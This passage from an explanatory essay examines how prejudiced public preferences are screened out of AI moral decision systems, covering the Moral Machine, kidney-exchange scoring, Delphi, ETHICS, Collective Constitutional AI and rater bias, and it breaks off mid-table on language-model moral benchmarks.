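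Age also differs from sex because everyone who lives long enough passes through each age. A rule that favoured women would burden the same people all their lives, whereas a rule that favoured the young would help each person early in life and burden them later. Over a whole lifetime, it might treat everyone equally, but only if the rule lasted that long. People who were already 80 when the first such cars arrived would bear the burden without having had the benefit.

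Harris disagrees with all of this, arguing that a person's life matters because it is hers and she wants to go on living. An 80-year-old can want this as much as a child does, and she doesn't have to justify it by how many years she has left. Savulescu replies that if a life's value depends on how much its owner values it, younger people may have stronger claims because they may value their lives more. But by that reasoning, a despondent teenager could have a weaker claim than a contented pensioner.

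Most of these arguments favour a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old. Even Harris's fair innings argument would, if he extended it from hospitals to cars. They disagree about choosing between a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old, so the suggestion that only large age gaps should count is a reasonable reading of them. But none of them refutes the view, which the German commission apparently held, that every person has equal standing at any age.

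### The arguments over disability

Health economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the years a patient gains multiplied by a score for quality of life. If blindness lowers the score from 1 to 0.8, giving a blind person 40 more years of life is worth 32 QALYs, and giving a sighted person 40 more years is worth 40. A utilitarian who accepted those scores and could save only one of them would save the sighted person.

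The result depends on whether the scores are right. Savulescu and colleagues cite considerable evidence that most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled, and surveys in which disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives. If this evidence is right, many people who prefer to save the less disabled person are relying on a false belief, and their preference is prejudiced even if they feel no ill will. Savulescu thinks there is a strong argument for equal consideration of people who are blind, deaf or paralysed, because their mental lives are intact and they report being equally happy after adapting.

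With some disabilities, people may be satisfied because they have adapted to a loss by expecting less, so their satisfaction does not prove that they have lost nothing. But anyone who discounts their judgement for this reason still needs a better judge, and the evidence suggests that able-bodied people who imagine being disabled are not better judges.

Harris's argument doesn't depend on this evidence. He believes that disability is bad for people, but that a disabled person can value her life as much as anyone else does and therefore has an equal claim to be saved. Savulescu objects that this would give babies with profound impairments the same chance of a scarce donor heart as other babies. He thinks it would be unreasonable to give a permanently unconscious patient equal consideration for a transplant.

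People who see disability as a mere difference, like hair colour, would call the public's preference prejudice and remove it at the first stage. Savulescu and colleagues let deliberators rely on a moral claim during screening only if nobody contests it. The claim that disability is a mere difference is contested, so the preference should go on to the second stage. But deliberators who were sure it was prejudice would probably not see the claim as contested, and nothing in the procedure would stop them from discarding the preference early.

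### Choosing the theories and handling splits

Savulescu and colleagues used only three theories for lack of space, and the choice of theories affects the results. Two of the three, utilitarianism and simplified contractualism, are closely related. If people behind the veil of ignorance assume that they are equally likely to be anyone, the self-interested choice is the one with the highest average benefit, and Harsanyi used the same thought experiment to argue for utilitarianism. Rawls rejected the assumption of equal odds and thought that people would protect whoever ends up worst off. When utilitarians and simplified contractualists agree about saving more lives or saving the young, their agreement is therefore closer to one endorsement than two. If strict egalitarianism replaced simplified contractualism, only one of the three theories would support saving more lives.

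The preferences that most need filtering are those on which ethical theories disagree. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that when theories conflict, deliberators can give more weight to those that better reflect the public's views. For age, this counts the public's preference twice. Most Moral Machine respondents favour the young, so utilitarianism gains weight, and that extra weight then counts in favour of the young. Savulescu conceded in 2025 that it is unclear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way when they conflict, and that he had no definitive argument for favouring younger people.

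Savulescu and the ethicist Dominic Wilkinson proposed one compulsory step for allocating ventilators, followed by optional ones. Doctors would first save the greatest number by choosing the patients whose chances a ventilator would improve most and who would need it for the shortest time. A country could then add a lottery, priority for the young or some other rule. Savulescu and Wilkinson made the first step compulsory partly because it matched the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine, so the strength of a preference again counted as a reason to adopt it. Leaving the other steps to each country is practical for hospitals, but for cars it would let a local majority decide whether age and disability count, which CREP was supposed to prevent.

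Researchers have since tried using CREP to decide how much risk to allow in trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys of experts and the British public. The public was more cautious than the experts but gave no clear upper limit on risk. The paper, which Savulescu co-wrote, concedes that his group's earlier arguments for CREP "are not conclusive". It also describes a "regression problem": anyone who uses an ethical framework to set a limit must first decide which framework to use.

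## How filters work in models learned from people's choices

After someone decides which preferences to discard, by CREP or any other method, an engineer still has to remove them from the software. This can go wrong because a learned model stores preferences as numerical weights, and one weight can have the same effect as another.

The averaged model that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the Moral Machine data illustrates the difficulties of filtering. It summarizes the views of 1.3 million visitors in a single list of 23 weights, which an engineer can read and edit.

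### Editing the finished weights

Suppose the average list gives 1.0 point for each life saved, adds 0.9 if the person is an executive and subtracts 0.3 if the person is homeless. (These numbers are invented.) Saving one executive scores 1.9. Saving two homeless people scores 2 × (1.0 − 0.3) = 1.4, so the car saves the executive. If an engineer sets both status terms to zero, the scores become 1.0 and 2.0, and the car saves the two homeless people. The model already included the public's preference for saving more lives, but the two status terms together had outweighed it.

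Setting a character's term to zero makes that character equal to an ordinary adult only if the ordinary adult's term is also zero. Noothigattu and colleagues counted each of the 20 kinds of character and the total number of characters, which is the sum of those 20 counts, so people's choices cannot determine how much of a character's value belongs to the total and how much to the character. A model that gave 0.7 points for each life, plus 0.3 for an ordinary adult, 1.2 for an executive and nothing extra for a homeless person, would make the same choices as the model above. But if an engineer set its executive and homeless terms to zero, both would be worth 0.7 and an ordinary adult 1.0. She should instead work out what each character is worth in total and make those totals equal.

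The legal override in Noothigattu and colleagues' design would not ensure compliance with Germany's section 1e. That section does not specify whom a car should save, so a score that includes age would still decide many dilemmas. To comply, the engineer would have to change the score itself. Noothigattu and colleagues regarded adding more ethical and legal principles, one at a time, as the most important next step.

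### Why retraining can bring a preference back

The engineer could instead delete status from the data and fit the model again, rather than edit the weights. But this can restore much of the preference through a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a forbidden one.

Suppose respondents chose which victims to spare, and the victims varied in clothing and social status. The fitted model has a weight of 0.5 on status and 0.1 on clothing, and in the data each extra unit of clothing quality goes with 0.6 extra units of status. If the engineer deletes the status weight after training, the clothing weight stays at 0.1. If she retrains without status, the clothing weight rises to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, because it now includes the effect of the higher status that goes with better clothes. This formula is exact for ordinary linear regression. In the kind of model Noothigattu and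 colleagues used, all the weights would also shrink somewhat, because the missing feature makes people's choices look more random.

The new clothing weight is four fifths of the old status weight. How much this favors rich people depends on how reliably clothing indicates wealth. If each extra unit of status goes with 0.6 extra units of clothing quality, someone one unit higher in status has an average advantage of 0.56 in the original model, 0.24 in the retrained one and 0.06 in the edited one. With a more reliable proxy, or several proxies together, the retrained model would favor rich people almost as much as the original.

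These proxies form only when features are correlated in the training data. The Moral Machine shuffled its attributes, so little else in a dilemma revealed whether a character was an executive or homeless, and retraining without status would have done less harm. Attributes in records of real patients or pedestrians aren't shuffled. An engineer training on such records should keep the forbidden feature during training, so that its influence goes into its own weight, and then neutralise that weight. This requires data on the feature, and the Moral Machine has none on race.

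Respondents can also guess a feature that the survey leaves out. Someone who reads that a patient drinks heavily may picture a poor man and reject him for being poor. The model's weight on drinking then partly reflects contempt for poor people, and the engineer can't separate that from respondents' views on drinking.

### A kidney exchange whose respondents chose the features

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. A computer finds the possible swaps, and often several sets of swaps allow the same number of transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested whether the public's preferences could break such ties. Before asking people to choose between patients, they asked which features should count.

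The researchers asked 100 online workers to name four features that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. They sorted the answers into categories and kept only those that had more supporters than opponents and that the existing American system did not already use. Age had 80 supporters and 10 opponents. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, had 53 supporters and 5 opponents, and general health had 44 and 9. Support then fell sharply, to 18 for having dependents and 9 for criminal record, so the researchers used only the top three. Most respondents did not find race acceptable, and the model did not include it.

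This procedure lets the public do some of the filtering, but it does not remove every discriminatory preference, since respondents overwhelmingly approved of using age. The researchers' decisions also affected the results. They acknowledged that using age as an example in the instructions probably led more respondents to name it, and that many more people might have approved of using criminal records if asked about them directly.

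Freedman and colleagues then showed 289 other people every pairing of eight imaginary patients, which produced 8,092 choices. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The researchers gave each patient a score such that a respondent choosing between patients with scores p and q picks the first with probability p/(p + q).

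| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

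The scores imply that a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks would be chosen over a 70-year-old with the same habits and health about 93% of the time.

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants possible that day. Among the solutions that reach this number, it picks the one with the highest total patient score. Freedman and colleagues compared it with the standard algorithm in 20 simulations of a kidney exchange, each covering five years. Both algorithms matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard one matched every type of patient at roughly that rate, whereas the adapted one matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all the difference was among patient-donor pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

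The size of the scores hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced them with numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the algorithm matched almost the same proportion of each type of patient. Discounting a preference instead of deleting it may therefore leave its effect almost unchanged. Where scores only break ties, an engineer could shrink younger patients' advantage by 99% and change almost nothing, as long as the patients stayed in the same order.

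Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, because they thought that would need input from patients, donors and surgeons. They also acknowledged that leaving race out "still leaves open the possibility of more subtle and hidden forms of bias". Their study could not detect such bias because it recorded which patient people chose but not why.

### What people say about their reasons

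Interviews can recover some of those reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 Americans how they would allocate kidneys and had them explain their choices between pairs of patients. Almost all of them said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count.

Age was less simple. Nearly everyone raised it early as a relevant feature, and many used it as a stand-in for life expectancy. If an engineer deleted age from a model of their choices but kept the number of years a patient would gain, much of their preference for the young would survive. Whether that is the right result can't be determined from the model's weights, because it would be correct for people who cared about life expectancy all along, while anyone who thinks age should make no difference would consider years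 gained a proxy that the filter had missed.

Some participants looked for proxies themselves. Three thought that using criminal records could worsen existing systemic biases, and another urged caution about obesity because it can result from a person's social and economic circumstances.

The interviews also suggest that a sum of separate weights is a poor description of how people decide. Half of the participants used thresholds or similar rules. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Two counted dependents only if the dependents were young, or if the patient was young, which they took as a sign that the dependents were too. A model that captured this rule would still use age in its term for dependents after an engineer deleted the main age weight. The engineer could instead enter the same age for every patient. This also works for neural networks,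 which have no single weight for age, but other features could still reveal a patient's age.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then found himself using them as a sign of quality of life. This weakens the case for letting respondents choose the features in advance, since people may not know which features they will rely on until they face a choice.

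### What averaging does to a minority

The method used to combine the preferences left after filtering affects how much influence any surviving prejudice has. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied Noothigattu and colleagues' averaging in a population of two groups. Members of each group agree with one another, and the minority makes up a share α < 1/2 of the population.

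Each group's list of weights can be drawn as an arrow. Only the direction matters, because doubling every weight changes no choices. Let A be the majority's arrow and D the minority's, both of length 1. The car follows an arrow C, which points in the direction of (1 − α)A + αD. If dilemmas are equally likely to come from every direction, then, among the dilemmas on which the groups disagree, the minority gets its way in this fraction of cases:

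(angle between C and A) ÷ (angle between D and A)

The minority wins a smaller fraction of disputed dilemmas than its share α, and that fraction shrinks as the groups' views diverge. A 30% minority whose preference vector is at right angles to the majority's wins about 26% of disputed dilemmas. If the angle is 150 degrees, it wins only 12.5%.

These figures assume that everyone answers honestly. People who know how the system works could exaggerate to pull the average towards their own view. Feffer and his co-authors therefore looked for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a pair of reported arrows that neither group could improve on by changing its own report alone. Their main result has two parts:

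- An equilibrium exists if and only if the angle between A and D is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)).
- In every equilibrium, C = A, so the majority wins every disputed dilemma.

The majority wins because it can always choose a report that cancels the minority's. A 30% minority can pull the average at most about 25 degrees away from the majority's report, so the majority reports an arrow 25 degrees to the other side of its true one. For a minority of this size, an equilibrium exists as long as the groups' true views are less than about 155 degrees apart. Beyond that, one group always has a reason to change its report.

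Visitors to the Moral Machine clicked on pictures in what looked like a game, so they had little reason to answer strategically. The result matters more for a public consultation that participants know will be binding.

### When the prejudiced group is the majority

Averaging weakly filters out prejudice when prejudiced respondents are a minority, because they win less than their share of disputed dilemmas. A prejudiced majority wins more than its share. If 70% of respondents were prejudiced, they would win about 74% of disputed dilemmas when the arrows representing the two groups' preferences are at right angles, and 87.5% when the angle is 150 degrees. They would win all of them in any equilibrium where respondents answer strategically.

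An engineer could use the median of each weight instead of the average. In the two-group model, the majority would then decide every disputed dilemma, even if everyone is honest. A median would therefore adopt a majority's prejudice in full but completely remove a minority's. For example, if 12% of Moral Machine visitors always spared women and the rest had no view, the median weight on sex would be close to zero.

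Another option is to pick one respondent at random and use that person's weights. Each group's chance of winning then equals its share of the population, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. But the method could give every car in a country one bigot's opinions, and Feffer and his co-authors note that economists have called it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. All three methods treat a prejudiced majority the same as one that is right, so the engineer needs some other reason to overrule the prejudiced one.

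### Excluding respondents instead of answers

An analyst could also drop the prejudiced respondents altogether, but this would discard their other opinions too. Suppose 40% of respondents strongly prefer executives to homeless people (a weight of 1.0) and care a lot about whether pedestrians cross legally (a weight of 0.8). For the other 60%, the weights are 0.1 and 0.2. The table shows the average weights under each approach.

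| Approach | Preference for executives | Preference for legal crossers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Drop the prejudiced 40% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Keep everyone, delete the status preference | 0 | 0.44 |

Dropping respondents leaves some of the status preference in place. It also more than halves the weight on legal crossing, which the filter was not meant to change. If the people dropped come mainly from one region or age group, the remaining sample will also represent the public less well.

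Finding the prejudiced respondents is difficult too. A Moral Machine session had only two dilemmas designed to test status. If the analyst dropped everyone who favoured the higher-status side both times, she would lose a quarter of the visitors who clicked at random. If every visitor chose the higher-status side 67.5% of the time, which is the published average, she would lose about 46% of them. Many of the people she dropped might have agreed that status shouldn't count, since users who had favoured executives in the dilemmas tended to drop that preference when they got to the sliders.

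Excluding a respondent does have one advantage over deleting the status weight, because it also removes contempt that has affected other weights, such as the one on legal crossing. This makes exclusion most defensible where the analyst has independent evidence of the respondent's hostility, such as openly racist comments, and least defensible where the analyst has only a few clicks as evidence.

### Learning more about each person

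Analysts could identify prejudiced respondents more reliably if they had better models of individuals. Noothigattu and colleagues had about 14 answers from each visitor, from which to estimate 23 weights. They point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who assumed that people's weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's weights. This predicted Moral Machine choices more accurately, but it also moves each person's estimated weights towards the average. If a visitor's answers revealed little about how they weigh status, the model would assign them some of the general preference for executives. An analyst who excluded people for that preference would be penalising them partly for other people's answers.

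Asking more questions avoids this problem. Some of the same researchers worked with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, and modelled the views of a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered as many as 100 comparisons, which few members of the public would do, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

Active learning aims to get the same information from fewer questions by using a person's earlier answers to choose the most informative next one. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested it on simulated respondents. It worked better than random questions when people's views were fairly stable and the model could represent how they decided. When a simulated person's views changed drastically and there were many features to consider, it did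 no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. It also lost its advantage when the simulated people followed rules that the model could not express, for example when a linear model was fitted to answers from a decision tree. The interviews about kidneys suggest that many real people follow such rules.

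## How developers have screened public input to language models

Developers who train language models on public judgments do most of their filtering before training, by choosing who gives the judgments and discarding some of them. They do this because an engineer can't find a single weight for social status in a model's neural network and set it to zero.

### Keeping only what raters agree on

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether a language model can predict ordinary moral judgments. They hired English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and required them to pass a test before writing scenarios. Other workers then relabelled each scenario, and the researchers discarded scenarios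 with low agreement.

The researchers took about 11,000 more scenarios, which were longer, from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement among voters. To reduce bias, they also removed highly political or sexual posts. They avoided asking workers about divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

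They did all this mainly because they wanted a test with definite answers, and a scenario that splits its readers doesn't have one. An agreement threshold is sensible for a benchmark, but it is a poor filter against prejudice. Suppose 97 of 100 voters side with a landlord because they all look down on his tenant. The post stays in, with the landlord marked as right. If ten voters object, the post drops out, so people who notice a prejudice can get an example deleted but not corrected.

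For one of the five parts of ETHICS, workers ranked events by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, and Hendrycks and colleagues told them to answer as a typical person from the United States would. The instruction applied only to judgments of pleasantness, not of right and wrong. In one pair, workers compared finding out on your birthday that you have cancer with finding out on your wedding day.

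Hendrycks and colleagues ran two checks that give an idea of what their selection left out. Workers in India matched the labels for everyday moral judgments 93.9% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of some disagreement between cultures. They also collected about 1,000 Reddit posts that had divided voters, and tested whether three models trained on the agreed examples could tell these posts from clear-cut ones. The models scored 56%, 58% and 69% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, so training on agreed examples had taught them little about which cases people dispute.

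Later developers have kept the rule. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart with about 78,000 examples, also excludes those on which raters split.

### Delphi's biased answers and the repairs

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put its model Delphi online. Visitors could type in any situation and get a moral verdict, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes the model's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines about 1.7 million judgments from existing datasets, including the short everyday scenarios in ETHICS. The researchers said they had not tailored the contents to their own values.

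However, Delphi's developers included about 28,000 items in the bank to teach the model to call offensive or stereotyping posts bad. The items are based on social media posts that raters had checked for such content, and they make up 1.7% of the bank.

According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers. Delphi's website added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards required visitors to accept terms of use before asking anything.

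In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) later measured Delphi's bias. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement by Delphi as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall. It was highest, at 6.07%, for groups defined by social and economic position, such as poor and homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

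The pattern resembles the Moral Machine results, where the preference against homeless people was much stronger than the preference between the sexes. But some of Delphi's errors may have been descriptions of how the world is. When Jiang and colleagues changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%. The test was also easy, since it used plain statements about formal rights, while visitors to the website had looked for questions that the model would get wrong.

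Jiang and colleagues tried two repairs to Delphi. For the first, they took 78,131 questions that visitors had asked it, most of them about race, gender or other social identities, and had at least three crowdworkers per question correct the answers they thought were wrong. Adding these corrections to the training data produced a model called Delphi+, which had an error rate of 0.7%, compared with 1.3% for Delphi. The researchers only chose which subjects needed more judgments. Crowdworkers still supplied every label, and the researchers removed none of the existing ones.

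The second repair used rules to override the crowd's judgments. For each situation, the system collects Delphi's verdicts on the situation, paraphrases of it and its parts. It adds verdicts from ten general rules, such as "do not kill", which the researchers took from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It then marks which verdicts contradict one another and looks for the final judgment that leaves the fewest conflicts. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's verdict on achieving a greater good was positive, but the rules and its verdict on genocide outweighed this, so the final judgment was negative.

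The combined system was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on morally charged trick questions from the website and 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues regard this loss as small, but accuracy on the Norm Bank means agreement with the crowd's labels. If a rule corrected a prejudice that the crowd shared, the correction would count as a mistake. For the same reason, Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8% doesn't measure whether its judgments are free of prejudice.

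### The objection to averaging moral judgments

A few weeks after Delphi went online, Talat, Blix and colleagues criticized the project in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They pointed out that the workers behind the source datasets were, as far as anyone had recorded, overwhelmingly white and American, and that Delphi's researchers had no evidence for their claim to diverse views. But Talat and colleagues did not think a better sample would solve the problem.

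Their main argument, which they repeated in Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, starts from a famous contest in which visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the truth. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that someone could check. Moral questions have no such answer, so an average of moral judgments mostly reflects the status quo. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could reproduce that hostility. A model trained on typical opinion in the early 19th century might have defended slavery.

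Talat and colleagues also argued that people change such views through debate, and that a model's verdict leaves nobody to debate with. They called the result "populism without democracy". It relies on the opinions of a majority that never met, voted or agreed to have them used this way.

Delphi predicts the judgment that a rater would probably give, which is closer to a majority vote than to an average. The objection to averaging applies at least as strongly to a majority vote, which gives dissenters no influence. The agreement filter in ETHICS makes the problem worse because it removes many of the cases in which a status quo is under dispute.

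In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues conceded that crowds have systematic prejudices and that a model trained on their judgments will pick up those prejudices. The earlier paper had presented the Norm Bank as representative of "people's morality and ethics", but the 2025 article presents it as representative of particular participants, whom it describes as mostly educated, white and American.

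Jiang and colleagues still defended starting from the crowd's judgments. They argued that abstract principles conflict in ordinary situations, such as when a lie would spare someone's feelings, and that examples teach a model how people resolve these conflicts. They also argued that collecting many people's judgments makes researchers rely less on their own, but admitted that they could not avoid value-laden choices altogether. They proposed correcting the crowd's prejudices with general principles, as in Rawls's reflective equilibrium. This addresses the point about prejudice but not the one about debate, because the people whose judgments trained Delphi have no way to contest the corrected version either.

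The dispute led to an attempt to stop merging judgments. In December 2023, Delphi's lead author, Jiang, and its leading critic, Talat, gave a joint workshop talk, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality* (Jiang and Talat, 2023). Jiang observed that if one person approves of a kind lie and another condemns it, the average is neutral, the same as for wearing a blue shirt. Her group's next system, Kaleido, lists the values, rights and duties relevant to a situation and marks whether each supports or opposes it.

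This keeps unpopular considerations from being left out. But OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote the lists that Kaleido learned from, so a consideration that GPT-4 overlooked was unlikely to appear. To check for gaps, the researchers asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with the listed values and whether their own perspective was missing. They agreed with 83% of the items. Overall agreement did not differ significantly between groups, but agreement on particular items did. For example, conservatives were 63% more likely than liberals to accept personal responsibility as a consideration against giving people things for free.

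### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains them partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to compare and revise its own answers. In 2023, Anthropic ran a public consultation with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region, helped to write an alternative constitution (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

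The participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then filtered the statements twice.

The organisers first moderated the public's statements, removing any that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible. Only the removal of hateful statements addressed prejudice. Deciding which statements were infeasible required technical judgment, and the organisers included the company that would have to carry out the public's requests.

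The second filter was agreement across groups. Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and in this case it found two. It scores each statement by estimating the share of each group that agrees and multiplying the shares. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 30% of the other scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, while one supported by 65% of each group scores 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42. If the first group is twice as large as the second, the first statement would win a simple vote by 70% to 65%, despite its lower score. The method therefore helps prevent a large group from imposing its views on a smaller one, which averaging and majority voting do not.

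It also removes sincere views on both sides of a disagreement. Some participants wanted the model to put the common good above individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. The final constitution omitted both statements, though neither was hateful.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on making AI accessible to disabled people. Huang and colleagues tested both models on a benchmark of questions about two people from different social groups. When the text doesn't give the answer, a biased model relies on a stereotype. The model with the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories, which included age, disability, race and economic status. The two models were about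 equally good at mathematics and general knowledge.

This is encouraging because it shows that public input need not make a model more prejudiced, but it doesn't show that the screening was responsible. Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on a screened public constitution with one trained on the company's. To measure the effect of the screening, they would have had to train a third model on the statements as submitted.

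### Hateful statements and unpopular ones

Projects like these combine rules that remove statements for their content with rules that remove them for lack of support. Both kinds can remove a prejudiced statement when few people share the prejudice, but when many do, only the content rules can. The table shows how three of the rules apply to four kinds of statement.

| Statement | Delete unless 95% agree | Remove hateful content | Require agreement across opinion groups |
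|---|---|---|---|
| A prejudice that few people share | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| A prejudice that nearly everyone shares | Keep | Remove, if moderators recognise it | Keep |
| A defence of a despised minority, with little support | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| A reasonable view that divides the public | Remove | Keep | Remove |

The second and third rows matter most for a group such as homeless people. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans would contain only two or three of them, far too few to form an opinion group on Polis, so requiring every opinion group to agree does not protect them. They depend on a moderator to recognise contempt for them.

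Moderation by content has the opposite weakness, since it removes whatever the moderators consider hateful. Publishing the removed statements, with the reason for each removal, would let outsiders check the moderators' decisions. Checking is easier with 1,127 statements than with 1.7 million judgments.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), the company reported asking over 1,000 people around the world to rank alternative answers to sensitive requests. It then used a model to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and examined where the two rankings differed. Participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopting some and declining others.

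Participants were more willing than OpenAI to let its models produce political content tailored to particular audiences. The company kept its restriction, citing the risk of large-scale, individualised political persuasion. Participants also wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it intended to allow this but needed to do more research and product work first.

Neither preference was prejudiced or discriminatory, and OpenAI did not treat them as such. It overruled the first because of what might happen if its models acted on it, and postponed the second for practical reasons. In Goodin's terms this was an output filter, because the company counted the answers and then declined to act on some of them. The public could see which of its preferences OpenAI had not adopted and why, whereas someone whose scenario was dropped from ETHICS never found out. But participants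 could only rank answers that OpenAI gave them, and the company made the final decision on every proposal.

### Prejudiced raters

Most of the people who shape a language model are paid raters, not participants in a consultation. They label posts as offensive or choose the better of two answers, and their prejudices affect the labels.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked Americans to rate how toxic posts were and measured the raters' beliefs, including racist ones. Raters who scored higher on racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A developer who used these raters' labels to filter toxic posts out of training data would therefore keep some of the racism and delete some harmless writing by Black people.

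Developers often give each item to several raters and take the majority view, as Jiang and colleagues did when they had people assess Delphi's answers. With three raters per item, this reduces errors only if prejudiced raters are a minority. If a share q of raters would mislabel a post out of prejudice, the majority gets it wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. For q = 10% this is 2.8%, and for q = 30% it is 21.6%. For q = 60% it is 64.8%, higher than the 60% error rate from asking one person.

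Some developers screen their raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers labelled a set of sensitive texts, gave the same texts to candidates and looked for people who agreed with them about 75% of the time or more. This test may well exclude openly racist applicants, but it also excludes people who disagree with the researchers for good reasons, and the two groups can't be told apart by their scores.

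*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam et al., 2022) describes a way to select raters without testing their opinions. The system predicts how each rater would label a new post, and the developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example that half its members are Black women. The verdict is that jury's predicted decision. Online content moderators who chose their own juries picked more diverse ones than the original pool of raters, which changed 14% of the decisions. Anyone who dislikes the verdicts can see who was on the jury. But identity is only a rough guide to opinion, so a jury chosen this way can still include prejudiced members.

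A third approach is to judge the reasons that people give. Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, returned to the kind of Reddit forum that ETHICS had used, but chose 600 posts because readers disagreed about them. A language model, GPT-5.1, read each comment and scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including fairness and freedom from biased language. For questions of fact, such as whether the person who posted had meant any harm, the weight of a comment is

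(justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias

The highest possible weight is 50. A comment that argues equally well but gets the worst score for bias has a weight of 10, so it takes five of them to balance one unbiased comment. The lowest weight is 2, so one excellent comment outweighs 24 of the worst. The system then looks for the account of the events that conflicts least with the weighted comments, and applies fixed rules to reach a verdict.

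The system's verdicts differed from the forum's in 62% of cases, and independent human evaluators agreed with the system 86% of the time. The discount for bias can't explain the whole difference. The forum's verdict follows the comment with the most votes, so counting every comment equally might also have changed many results, and a small shift could change the verdict on these posts.

Of these methods, this one separates hateful statements from unpopular ones most directly, because a lone dissenter who argues carefully can prevail over a crowd. But GPT-5.1 can score only what people write, so a commenter who despises poor people but sounds fair will get a high score, while someone angry about being treated with contempt may lose points for tone.

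## What current AI models prefer in life-and-death choices

Developers screen the judgments used to train a language model, but they rarely consider crashes or transplants when they do. Most models will answer questions about these choices, and researchers have collected several hundred thousand of their answers. Some models' answers match the public's preferences for the young or for people of high status, while others show the opposite preferences. Changing the wording of a question can change the result.

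### Benchmarks that reward discrimination

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Kazuhiro Takemoto gave each of 75 models or model versions up to 10,000 written Moral Machine dilemmas. He measured the Euclidean distance between each model's nine AMCEs and the human ones.

Larger models came closer to the human list. The models ranged from 270 million to about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. On average, a model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer, especially the small ones.

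This is good news only if the human list is a good target. The table gives the distances for invented models that match people on every attribute except those described.

| Invented model | Distance from the human list |
|---|---|
| Ignores status | 0.35 |
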